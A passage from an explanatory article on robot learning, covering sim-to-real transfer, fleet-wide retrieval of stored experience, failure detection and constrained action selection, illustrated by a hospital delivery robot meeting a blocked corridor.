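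Researchers have since replaced it with larger simulated libraries. Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2025) released more than 53 million simulated grasps in *GraspGen*, and *GraspGen-X* (2026) describes a training set of about 175 million grasps covering 25 computer-generated gripper designs.

In industry, some of Dex-Net's creators have turned to real data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, began by training its parcel-sorting robots in simulation. By January 2025 the robots had recorded 200,000 hours of real work, and the company used 20 million images from that work to train a new model. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg report in *PRIME-1* that the new model's estimates of grasp success had 16% less error than those of the company's previous best model. These are the company's own figures, but they fit a sensible pattern in which simulation gets robots working and real experience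 then improves them.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Simulation has worked especially well for walking. The robotics company Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid practise walking for millions of attempts, then installed the resulting policy on a physical robot, which could also walk. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that essentially every company making humanoids now uses this method. The company Skild trained a policy in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the policy could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half. Drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing.

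Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and flying, but calls it "notoriously unreliable for robot manipulation". Handling an object involves changing contact between edges and surfaces, slight deformation of materials, and friction from microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Walking also depends on contact, but mostly between the robot's feet and the ground. Developers know the robot's body in detail and can vary the simulated terrain.

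The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is more optimistic about manipulation. It argues that if simulation alone can produce real-world skills, progress will depend on building richer virtual worlds rather than collecting private datasets. Its researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated trajectories in 94,200 different environments, and a real robot using the resulting model could do tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. However, the researchers left out tasks that involved inserting parts into holes, handling cloth or anything that needed accurate simulation of fluids. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed did not share Ai2's optimism.

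Of the delivery robot's four choices, waiting and taking the detour seem most suitable for simulation because the robot touches nothing, although it still has to avoid people. Pushing the bed is manipulation, so the simulator also has to model the physics of contact. Asking a nurse involves no difficult physics, but it depends on how people react, which simulators reproduce badly.

### ENPIRE's eight robot stations

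*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the same task in simulation and on physical robots. It used eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent, an AI program that writes, runs and revises software.

With some human guidance, the agents first wrote programs to reset the objects after each attempt and judge whether it had succeeded. They then worked without supervision. Each agent read research papers, changed the training code, tested the result on its own robot and studied the records to decide what to change next.

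The agents exchanged training methods through Git, software that programmers use to track and combine changes to code. An agent could copy a successful change from another station into its own program. In one run, a method that kept the policy close to demonstrated behaviour raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. The shared methods were like RoboEarth's recipes, but for training a robot rather than carrying out a task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several similar systems whose coding agents worked entirely or mainly with simulated robots.

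ENPIRE's policies reached a 99% success rate on real tasks, including putting pins into holes and cutting a cable tie, when allowed up to eight retries. A policy that succeeded on only 44% of tries would also reach 99% with eight independent tries. ENPIRE's tries were not independent, because the robot could respond to its last mistake, and Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. But a successful retry does not undo the harm if, for example, a delivery robot pulls out a patient's drip.

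Going from one station to eight cut the time needed to learn Push-T, in which a robot slides a T-shaped block into a marked position, from about five hours to two. For inserting pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. However, the total station time used for Push-T rose from about five hours to 16. With more stations, the agents spent more time summarising each other's work, which left the robots idle, and the amount of text they processed grew faster than the number of stations.

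Xiao and colleagues also compared three coding agents on Push-T, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on hardware. The researchers blame real-world variations in friction and in how the robots and the block moved.

The agents worked out a solution in each setting, so this did not directly test copying a finished policy from a simulator to a robot. Three agents are also too few to give a general failure rate. The result is still a clear warning, because a shared store that accepted simulated success as proof would have accepted the work of all three.

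A solution from another simulator did carry over. An agent found that a VLA succeeded more often if planning software first moved the gripper above the object, and a real robot then used the same strategy to pick up scissors. This strategy is general, so it probably depends less on exact friction than the force and timing of a push do.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers often check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real robots, then calculating how closely the scores agree. Pearson's correlation is 1 if the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation uses the same scale but compares only the rankings.

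The simulators vary widely. *PolaRiS* (2025) creates a virtual copy of a real room and its objects from a user's scan. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends this approach to soft objects, while *WorldComposer* (2026) generates varied scenes. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical test with video generated by a neural network. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), from the Ai2 project, and *X2Real* (2026) compare scores from large sets of simulated tasks with real results. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares nine robot models on a simulated and a real leaderboard.

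| Study | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies on a range of tasks | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects, with results from 752 real tasks | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
| *WorldComposer* | Four kinds of policy on three tasks | Pearson 0.91 |
| *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* | Tasks including soft objects | At least 0.897 |
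| *X2Real* | Success rates on general manipulation, then on all tasks | 0.96, then 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Nine models across two leaderboards | Spearman 0.18 to 0.58 |

Most of these correlations are high, so a good simulator can help developers decide which policies to test on real robots. The results from Liu and colleagues are a serious exception. Performance fell most on tasks that needed precise alignment or complex contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes. Some of the disagreement may have other causes, since the two leaderboards shared only six tasks, and most models succeeded so rarely that a few attempts could change their rank.

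A high correlation also does not mean the simulated success rate is correct. If every policy succeeded half as often in simulation as in reality, Pearson's correlation would still be 1. In *GSWorld* (2025), one kind of policy succeeded in 50% of real attempts and 41% of simulated ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality. In one *X2Real* task, the rates were fairly close, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation, but the robot behaved differently in the two settings.

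Another problem with applying these results to the proposal is that the policies in *X2Real*, *GSWorld* and *Interactive World Simulator* had learned from real data, so they had no chance to exploit the simulator's errors during training. A store of simulated solutions would contain policies selected for their high scores in the simulator. Those scores are more likely to be inflated, and a correlation measured on other policies may not apply to these policies. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even small differences between a simulator and the world can make it hard to improve real performance by pursuing a higher simulated score.

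### What label a simulated entry needs

The second premise holds for some kinds of solution and fails for others. There is good evidence for walking and for grasping rigid objects, and much weaker evidence for precise contact, soft materials and encounters with people. A simulated entry in the shared store should therefore carry a label that lets engineers judge which kind it is. Two hypothetical entries for the blocked corridor might look like this:

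| | Drive round by the side passage | Push an empty bed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Name, version and robot model | Name, version and robot model |
| What the engineers varied | Passage width, lighting, people's walking speed | Bed weight, wheel friction, floor surface |
| What the simulator left out | People who step back to let the robot pass | Loose sheets, drip tubes, worn brakes |
| Confirmed on a real robot | Yes: 50 runs in this building, no contact with anyone | No |

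The last row should include the number of real trials and how the testers counted a success. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so fifty perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. The label should also include whether the testers allowed retries, because retries greatly affect a figure such as ENPIRE's 99%.

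Simulated solutions will be hardest to confirm in the dangerous cases that make simulation attractive. A hospital can test the detour with staff watching, but it cannot push occupied beds around to check a simulator's result. It can still use those simulations as a reason for caution. If the simulated robot pulls out a drip while pushing a bed, the real one should avoid that action, and if the simulation was wrong, the result is probably a late delivery. A smooth simulated push is not enough reason on its own to try it with a patient in the bed.

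## Matching a new situation to stored experience

A shared store helps the delivery robot only if the robot can find the entry that suits the corridor in front of it. Retrieval means searching the store for past experience that resembles a given situation. It is the first step of case-based reasoning, a decades-old approach to artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by adapting its solution to a similar old one. The standard cycle has four steps, which might go like this for the blocked corridor:

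1. Retrieve: the robot searches for earlier blockages that resemble this one.
2. Reuse: it takes the solution from the closest case, such as the side passage, and fits it to its own position and route.
3. Revise: the side passage turns out to be locked, so a porter shows the robot another way round.
4. Retain: the store keeps the revised case and its outcome for later searches.

The proposal amounts to case-based reasoning by a whole fleet, since one robot could retrieve a case that another had retained.

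The choice of match depends on how the program measures resemblance. Many current systems use a neural network to turn each camera image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike. The program calculates the distance between the new image's embedding and each stored one, then returns the entries with the smallest distances, even if those distances are large.

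### Searching while acting and searching while training

A robot can search the store when deciding how to move and use the matches as a guide. Engineers can instead use retrieval during training to select the records the policy learns from, and the robot then works without consulting the store.

When robots search stored experience as they act, adding or deleting an entry takes effect at once, but a wrong match can cause a wrong movement within a second, before anyone has checked it. If the search happens during training, engineers can test the new policy before a hospital robot uses it.

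Du, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Retrieval*, used retrieval to train a policy from a few expert demonstrations of a task and a large unlabelled dataset of mixed quality. They used the demonstrations as queries to find relevant parts of the dataset, then trained the policy on the demonstrations and the retrieved data. This worked 20% better than more complex methods across simulated and real tasks. *STRAP* (2024) matches parts of trajectories, so a robot learning to put a cup in a cupboard could borrow just the reaching movement from a quite different task.

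The proposal calls for retrieval at the moment of decision. The tests of that are fairly small, and their success rates are low.

### Looking up demonstrations in mid-task

In *RICL*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval at the moment of decision on a real robot arm. They gave an existing VLA one more round of training on 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks, such as moving a cup to the left. They paired each training example with four similar moments from other demonstrations, so that the VLA learned to use examples. After that, they taught it a new task by recording 20 demonstrations and adding them to its store.

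As the robot works, the system compares the view from one fixed camera with the stored views and adds the four closest moments to the VLA's input, including the actions that the demonstrator took. It then blends the closest stored action with the network's own prediction:

p = e^(−λd) p_stored + (1 − e^(−λd)) p_network

Here p is the probability of each possible action, d is the distance between the current image and the closest stored one, and λ is a constant that Sridhar and colleagues set to 10. p_stored is 1 for the stored action and 0 for all others. At a distance of 0, the robot copies the stored action exactly. The weight on that action falls to 37% at a distance of 0.1 and 5% at 0.3, so a poor match has little direct effect.

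The original VLA and a version with retrieval each attempted eight tasks ten times. The tasks involved unfamiliar objects, movements or surroundings. The original completed 2.5% of its attempts and the retrieval version completed 31.25%. Many more attempts got partway. The original often targeted the wrong object. For example, when told to move a dimpled plate used for steaming rice cakes, it moved the apple lying on the plate. The retrieval version once made the same mistake when its store held only five demonstrations.

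Training the original VLA on the 20 demonstrations for each task gave a success rate of 31.67%, almost the same as retrieval. Training on the demonstrations and also retrieving them raised it to 61.67%. A store can therefore replace some retraining, but in this test it worked best combined with training.

The system was fast enough. The search took less than a millisecond, though the store held only 20 demonstrations for each task, and the longer input made the robot about a third slower overall. Changes of scene were a more serious problem, because the system coped with small differences between the stored images and the current view but not with larger changes to the camera position or the surroundings. A hospital fleet would face both kinds of change, because its corridors differ and its robots may carry their cameras at different heights.

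Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, used demonstrations from a different body. Their policy treats the closest stored movement as a rough plan and predicts a correction to it:

action = stored action + correction

The researchers trained the policy on matching demonstrations from two bodies and left it unchanged, adding new tasks only to the store. In a simulated version of Push-T, the block-sliding task that ENPIRE's agents also worked on, success at seven untrained angles rose from 6.0% without retrieval to 34.9% with the full store. Much of the improvement at a given angle came before the store held a demonstration of that angle, so the policy was apparently interpolating between neighbouring cases.

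On five new tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, the policy succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. Replaying the closest stored movement without correction succeeded in 26.0%, and a policy without access to the store succeeded in 4.0%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having a good movement to copy, so the robot depended heavily on the match being right.

### Failures as search queries

The largest fleet experiment with retrieval used it in training. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, in which robots pool their own attempts at a task to improve a shared policy. The work, by Tsinghua University, the robot manufacturer AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, involved up to 96 robots.

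For each task, the researchers trained π0, an early VLA, on human demonstrations, then on corrections from people who watched the robots and took over when necessary. After that, the robots worked by themselves with no new human actions to imitate, while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

Yu and colleagues used robots' failures to choose which successful actions to train the policy on more often. A failure reveals a weakness in the policy but not what it should have done. The policy can learn that from successes, although many of them may be for parts of the task it already does well. If a robot failed to get the lid onto a phone box, the system looked for moments when other robots had succeeded with a similar lid. It trained the policy more often on those moments and never trained it to imitate a failed attempt.

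To compare moments, the system first converts the robot's observations into numbers. A vision network, copied from the VLA, divides each camera image into a 16 by 16 grid and describes each square with a list of numbers. The system averages these lists over blocks of four by four squares, which leaves a coarser grid of four by four that still records roughly where things are. It joins the results from the robot's three cameras into one long list h. The joint and gripper positions form a second list s, with 16 numbers. The two together make up the embedding z:

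z = [h/‖h‖ ; s/‖s‖]

‖h‖ is the magnitude of the vector h. Dividing each list by its magnitude puts the lists on a similar scale, so the image list doesn't outweigh the joint positions just because it has many more numbers. The vision network stays fixed while the policy learns so that old and new embeddings remain comparable.

The query covers up to three seconds (90 frames) of a failed attempt. It stops ten frames before the recorded end because the robot may have kept moving after the failure. This works well when a robot drops a screw or topples a lid. The query would miss a mistake whose effects appear a minute later, such as when a delivery robot takes a wrong turning and gets stuck later.

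### Aligning a failure with a success

Two robots rarely move at the same pace, so comparing only the frames at the same position in their recordings would miss many good matches. Yu and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences by stretching one of them in time. *STRAP* uses the same technique. The version here can start anywhere in the successful recording, and each query frame then matches a frame one or two places after the previous match.

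Let d(i, j) be the distance between the embedding of query frame i and that of frame j in the successful recording. D(i, j) is the lowest total distance for matching every query frame up to i, with frame i matched to frame j. The program calculates it row by row:

D(0, j) = d(0, j)

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 2)}

The best alignment ends at the smallest value in the last row. Dividing that value by the number of query frames gives the average cost.

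As a small example, suppose each frame has a single number instead of a long list. Let the query be (2, 4, 6) and one successful recording be (0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7). The query's three frames match the recording's second, fourth and fifth frames exactly, so every distance is zero and the average cost is 0.

The second recording, (0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8), has no perfect match. The table gives D for each pairing, with a dash where no permitted alignment exists.

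| Query frame | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | – | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | – | – | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The query's 4 and the recording's 5 differ by 1. The previous query frame could have matched either the 3, for a total distance of 1, or the 2, for a total distance of 0. The program adds the smaller total, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. The smallest number in the last row is 2, and dividing it by three frames gives an average distance of 2/3. The first recording is the better match.

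The system finds the best-matching stretch in each stored success and typically keeps the ten closest matches. It adds a second of recording before and after each match so that the policy also learns how the robot got into position and what it did next.

### Turning matches into training

The system trains the policy on short sequences of actions, each lasting about a second, and gives every sequence a priority w. After each search it updates the priorities:

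new w = ρ × old w + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the sequence that lies inside a retrieved stretch. The factor ρ, set at 0.88, gradually reduces the effect of old matches. A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies wholly inside a retrieved stretch, its priority becomes 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. If it lies wholly outside, its priority becomes 0.44. The chance of choosing a sequence for training is its priority divided by the total of all priorities, so the policy trains on the sequence inside the stretch about 3.3 times as often as on the one outside.

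The training itself is ordinary imitation learning. With P(i) for the chance of choosing sequence i, it reduces the average

L = −Σ P(i) log π(Aᵢ | oᵢ, g)

where Aᵢ is the sequence of actions, oᵢ the observation before it and g the instruction. π0 doesn't provide these probabilities in a convenient form, so the researchers used a related measure of error in practice.

Yu and colleagues also support the method mathematically. In a simplified task made of independent stages, the value of practising a stage is proportional to the square of the robot's failure rate there, so a stage it fails 20% of the time should get four times the credit of one it fails 10% of the time. They prove that a small enough training step with retrieval works better than one that treats all successes equally, provided the search gives more weight to the stages that fail more often. This explains why good retrieval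 should help, but they assume that the retrieval is good.

The ten matches all raise priorities in the same way, however dissimilar they are to the failure, and Yu and colleagues describe no cutoff beyond which the system rejects a match. If a robot failed in a way that no other robot had overcome, the system would still train the policy more on the ten least dissimilar successes.

### Keeping 96 robots learning

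Cloud servers trained and ran the policy, while the robots sent images and received about one second of actions at a time. A complete recording of one attempt at packing a phone took up 1.58 gigabytes, so the system kept it at the robots' site until a person had labelled the outcome, then uploaded it separately from more urgent messages.

In one run of nearly seven hours, excluding lunch, 22 of the 96 robots had a fault, and a fault interrupted the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted each affected robot's software while the others carried on, and discarded any action it had calculated before the restart, because that action would have been based on an outdated view. Faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' total time. The fleet made 9,834 attempts. The researchers estimated from the recorded timings that it would have made only a third as many if every robot had waited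 for the slowest before each update.

### What the fleet gained

The five tasks were arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone, screwing together a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The researchers tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The table gives the success rates after each stage of training.

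| Task | Robots in the final stage | Demonstrations | Human corrections | Fleet experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Mean | | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Human corrections produced the larger gain, raising the success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%, but the fleet's own experience then removed most of the remaining failures. Flower arranging had little room to improve and gained one success in 120. The final policies also did better than six people operating the same kind of robot, who averaged about 81%. These people worked by remote control rather than with their own hands, and their skill varied widely. One packed the phone correctly in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others managed 19.

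The best evidence for retrieval itself comes from phone packaging with 16 robots. The policy started with a success rate of 79.2%. Training on all the fleet's successes equally, without retrieval, lowered the rate to 64.2%, while using retrieval to choose successes by their resemblance to failures raised it to 86.7%.

The benefit depended on the settings, though. Without the extra second on either side of each match, success fell to 57.5%, lower than with no retrieval. Making old matches fade slightly faster, with ρ at 0.8, reduced success to 70.8%. The researchers' margins of error account for chance variation in the 120 test attempts but not for differences between training runs, so some of these gaps might shrink if the training were repeated.

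Larger fleets generally did better, but they also collected more experience, because each robot worked for the same length of time. The experiment therefore can't show whether 96 robots working for a day learn more than 16 robots working for six days. Training with only eight robots lowered success on the stool from 81.7% to 75.0% and on phone packaging from 79.2% to 70.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that eight robots may not have collected enough varied successes to match the failures.

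The method also outperformed each of two others by about 12 percentage points on average, but the comparison was uneven. One alternative trained on a single robot for 30 to 100 attempts. The other, RECAP, which also learns from human corrections, had one round of improvement instead of the several its inventors used. The results show that the whole system worked well, but give little evidence about which method would do best with equal data.

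People still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene, which is less work than steering a robot but grows with the fleet. All the robots were AgiBot G2s, and each policy did one task. Because of the one-task limit, the results are less relevant to a hospital than one might expect from the number of robots. When a robot failed to close a phone box, every recording in the store was of a robot packing a phone, so the search only had to find the right moment. A hospital's store would contain recordings of many tasks, so the search would also have to find the right task.

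### The empty bed and the occupied bed

Suppose the fleet's store has two relevant entries. In one, a robot pushed an empty bed aside in the east corridor during the day. In the other, a robot met an occupied bed in the west corridor at night and asked a nurse. The delivery robot now faces an occupied bed in the east corridor during the day.

Three numbers describe each case: 0 for east or 1 for west, 0 for day or 1 for night, and 0 for empty or 1 for occupied. The new case is (0, 0, 1), the empty bed is (0, 0, 0) and the earlier occupied bed is (1, 1, 1). The new case is at distance 1 from the empty bed and √2, or about 1.41, from the earlier occupied one, so the search returns the empty bed and its advice to push.

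This is a false match because the situations are close by the program's measure but call for different actions. Engineers could correct it by giving occupancy more weight. If they multiply that number by three, the distance to the empty bed becomes 3 and the occupied bed is the nearer case. But an image embedding has no separate number for occupancy. It reflects the whole picture, and a patient under a blanket may change little of it. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a system that matches only the wording of the instruction, which lets one robot use a demonstration from a different kind of robot. That would not help here either, because "Take these medicines to the ward" is the same instruction whether the bed is empty or occupied.

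In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches go wrong. They used the RICL approach in simulation, with 25 tasks and ten attempts at each, and left out the formula that reduces the influence of distant matches. When they searched with moments from expert demonstrations, 87.2% of the matches came from the same task, compared with 51.8% when the robot searched from positions it had reached by itself.

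That drop weakens the case for the proposal. Expert demonstrations mostly show a task going well, but a robot needs help when it has drifted into a position that no expert would have reached. Testing the search on these demonstrations can therefore make it look much more reliable than it will be in use.

The same experiment suggests that a match from another task can still be useful. A robot told to turn on a stove mostly retrieved demonstrations of turning on the stove and putting a pan on it, and it succeeded every time. Putting a bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer and putting it on top of the cabinet were repeatedly matched with each other because the scenes looked alike, yet the robot sometimes succeeded at both tasks. The VLA also receives the instruction, which may be enough to correct a misleading example.

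Even random demonstrations gave a success rate of 26.0%, compared with 40.0% for matching by image. Adding the robot's joint positions to the search improved the matches by the usual measures, but the success rate was slightly lower, at 36.8%. Liu and colleagues found that none of the three ways of matching was clearly best. They conclude that a good retrieval score doesn't reliably predict that the robot will perform well.

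A VLA can sometimes ignore a bad example because it has other information to go on, such as the instruction in the bowl case. In the bed case, the robot would have to get that information by seeing the patient, which it has failed to do.

### Recognising that nothing fits

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to set a maximum distance. If the nearest entry is farther away than that, the robot assumes the store has no answer and waits or asks. Engineers can choose the limit by taking cases they know the store covers and measuring how far each is from its nearest match. A limit that accepts 95% of these cases will wrongly reject about 5% of similar ones. It gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar cases it will wrongly accept, because nobody has a representative sample of situations the hospital has never had.

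Distances also need a sensible scale. A difference of two units means little in a feature that varies a great deal and may mean a lot in one that hardly varies at all. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

distance(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

x is the new embedding, μ is the average embedding in the training data, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. If bed height has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a bed 8 centimetres higher than average scores 4.

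In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) apply this distance to the last layer of a VLA and combine it with a second detector that catches other kinds of failure. Their method needs no recordings of failures, which is useful where failures are rare or dangerous to collect. They report that it detects failures early and reliably in simulated and real tests, often better than methods that need much more computation.

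Other detectors learn from failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents VLA-TuG, a small add-on that reads a VLA's internal layers and learns from what happens before the failure in failed attempts. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected up to 30% more failures early than the best comparable method. It also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot decide whether to retry or call for help.

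VLA-TuG's developers set limits on how many failures it may miss and how many false alarms it may raise, then checked whether those limits held on new tasks. They held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives. Even in the best result, the limits failed in about one run in seven, and new tasks are where a robot most needs the warning.

Even if a detector stayed within its error limits, many of its alarms would be false if unfamiliar situations were rare. If 50 of 1,000 blocked corridors were unlike anything in the store, a detector that missed 10% of unfamiliar cases and raised false alarms in 10% of familiar ones would catch 45 of the 50. It would also raise 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its calls to staff would be unnecessary. A hospital might accept that, but nurses who usually find nothing wrong may start to answer more slowly.

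None of this solves the problem of the occupied bed. A detector of unfamiliar situations flags those that are far from stored experience, but the corridor looks normal, so the false match is close. A detector that predicts failures flags signs that the robot is about to fail at its task, but a robot could push an occupied bed out of the way smoothly, without showing any of those signs.

To catch a false match, the robot needs to check the facts that made the stored solution right. The entry for pushing the bed could list "the bed is empty" as a condition, much as RoboEarth's recipes listed the skills a robot needed. The robot would then have to confirm this by getting a better view, reading a sensor in the bed or asking a member of staff. It could also compare several matches instead of relying on the nearest one. If some of the ten closest cases ended in a push and others in a call to a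 nurse, that disagreement is a reason to ask for help. The retrieval experiments described here included neither check, and the first works only if someone thought to record that the bed must be empty.

The third premise is therefore only partly true. Robots of one model can find useful matches within a single task, and the phone-packaging results show that this can make a shared policy much more reliable. There is no comparable evidence for a robot that searches a large, mixed store in the middle of a problem, and the detectors that should warn it when nothing fits are not yet dependable on new tasks. The delivery robot could reasonably use a match to suggest a detour, since a mistake would usually delay it by a few minutes, but it should not push the bed based on a match alone.

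## Choosing the best action among those permitted

Suppose the shared store has returned several past cases, and together they suggest four things the delivery robot could do about the bed. Under the proposal, the robot first discards every action outside its permitted set, then takes the one with the highest action value from those that remain:

chosen action = argmax Q(o, a), over the actions a in P(o)

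Here o is what the robot observes, Q(o, a) is the estimated value of action a, P(o) is the set of permitted actions, and "argmax" means the action with the largest value. If P(o) is empty, the robot takes a safe default action that its engineers chose in advance.

Suppose actions are scored from 0 to 1, with pushing the bed at 0.9, taking a detour at 0.6, asking a nurse at 0.5 and waiting at 0.3. The hospital forbids robots to push a bed unless they have confirmed that it is empty, and this robot has not, so it takes the detour. If a sign marked the ward on that route as closed, the robot would ask the nurse.

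The 0.9 may be a fair estimate of what it measures. Pushing is quick, and if the reward covers only punctuality and damage to the robot, pushing is the best choice. Because nobody thought to include drip tubes in the reward, permission has to be separate from value, so that no score, however high, can return pushing to the set of permitted actions.

Stopping and calling for help is usually a safe default for the delivery robot, but stopping in front of a fire door may not be safe.

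The proposal's rule requires an action to be safe enough, then ranks the permitted actions by usefulness. This differs from always choosing the safest action. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 whose robots predict the outcomes of several plans and select the safest, which, taken literally, would keep many robots in their charging bays.

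A VLA does not naturally work this way, because it outputs a movement rather than a list of options with scores. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that a VLA does not represent what its action will cause and cannot abstain. The paper therefore uses the VLA to propose actions, and a second model ranks them by their predicted results. A permission check could filter the proposals before the second model ranks them. But if every proposal were a way of pushing the bed, the check would reject them all and the robot would fall back on its default, even if a good detour were available.

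### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Action values are estimates, and some are too high by chance. Picking the highest favours those. If each estimate is the true value plus a random error ε that averages zero, then

E[max (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≥ max Q(a)

*Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits this explanation to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) illustrates it with actions that are all equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors. Suppose every action is truly worth 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate then depends on how many actions the robot compares:

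| Actions compared | Average highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

A larger store can therefore make the error worse if it grows by adding candidate actions with a few trials each, because the winner's score becomes more inflated. Adding more trials of the same actions improves the estimates. Four times as many independent trials halve the standard deviation, which would bring the average for 100 actions down from 0.75 to about 0.63.

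The error also spreads during training. Q-learning, which Google's door-opening arms used, bases each training target partly on the highest estimated value in the next state, so an overestimate there raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), overestimates spread more readily than underestimates because the program keeps selecting them.

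Double Q-learning reduces the problem by using one set of estimates to select an action and another to value it. As *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains, an overestimate in the first set then has less effect on the score. A hospital could do something similar by choosing an action with half its records and scoring it with the other half. The score would be less biased, but the hospital might still choose an action that had done well by chance in the first half.

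A more cautious remedy is to rank actions by a lower bound, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

L(a) = Q(a) − k × s/√n

Here n is the number of independent trials, s is the standard deviation of their results, and k sets the degree of caution. With k at 2 and s at 0.2, the order of the permitted actions changes:

| Action | Estimate | Trials | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.6 | 4 | 0.40 |
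| Ask | 0.5 | 100 | 0.46 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 100 | 0.26 |

The robot now asks the nurse, because four trials are too few to trust the detour's higher score. However, a good but unfamiliar action may never get the trials it needs unless staff arrange supervised ones. The formula also accounts only for random variation, so if all four detours took place on quiet Sundays, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

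Choosing the highest-value action also makes errors in the permission check more serious. Suppose the check wrongly permits pushing for 5% of occupied beds. Pushing has the highest value, so the robot will push every time the check fails, or about 50 times in 1,000 encounters with occupied beds. A robot that chose at random among the four actions would push only about 12 times. Ranking actions by a lower bound does not help if the store holds hundreds of successful pushes of empty beds.

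### Penalties and limits on average cost

Engineers can enforce restrictions on a robot's actions while its policy learns, while it acts, or both. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training. The reward becomes r − λc, where r is the task reward, λ is the size of the penalty, and c is 1 if something forbidden happens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose pushing has a 4% chance of pulling out a drip. A penalty of 5 for pulling it out lowers the value of pushing from 0.9 to 0.7, which still beats the detour. A penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.5, and the robot takes the detour. Engineers must choose a large enough penalty, and the policy has to learn the 4% risk from experience or simulation. *VLSA* (2025) objects that penalties make safety a soft objective and that nothing enforces a boundary once the robot is working.

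A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit on cost instead of a price. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a robot's problem, consisting of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost, and training looks for a policy that solves:

maximise J(π), subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

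J(π) is the expected total reward, as before, and d is the limit on the expected total cost. Training often finds such a policy by adjusting λ automatically, raising it when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the average cost is below d.

The limit applies to an average, so it allows individual violations. Ignoring the discount, a limit of 0.01 violations per delivery would allow about ten violations a day in a fleet that makes 1,000 daily deliveries. That may be acceptable for brushing against a wall, but not for a rule such as "never push an occupied bed".

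SafeVLA is a well-known attempt to train a VLA under such limits. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that methods like this often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method uses camera images to estimate the region in which the robot can still stay out of danger. It trains the robot to pursue reward inside that region and to recover near its edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, it reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. This is a large improvement, but the remaining safety cost is well above zero.

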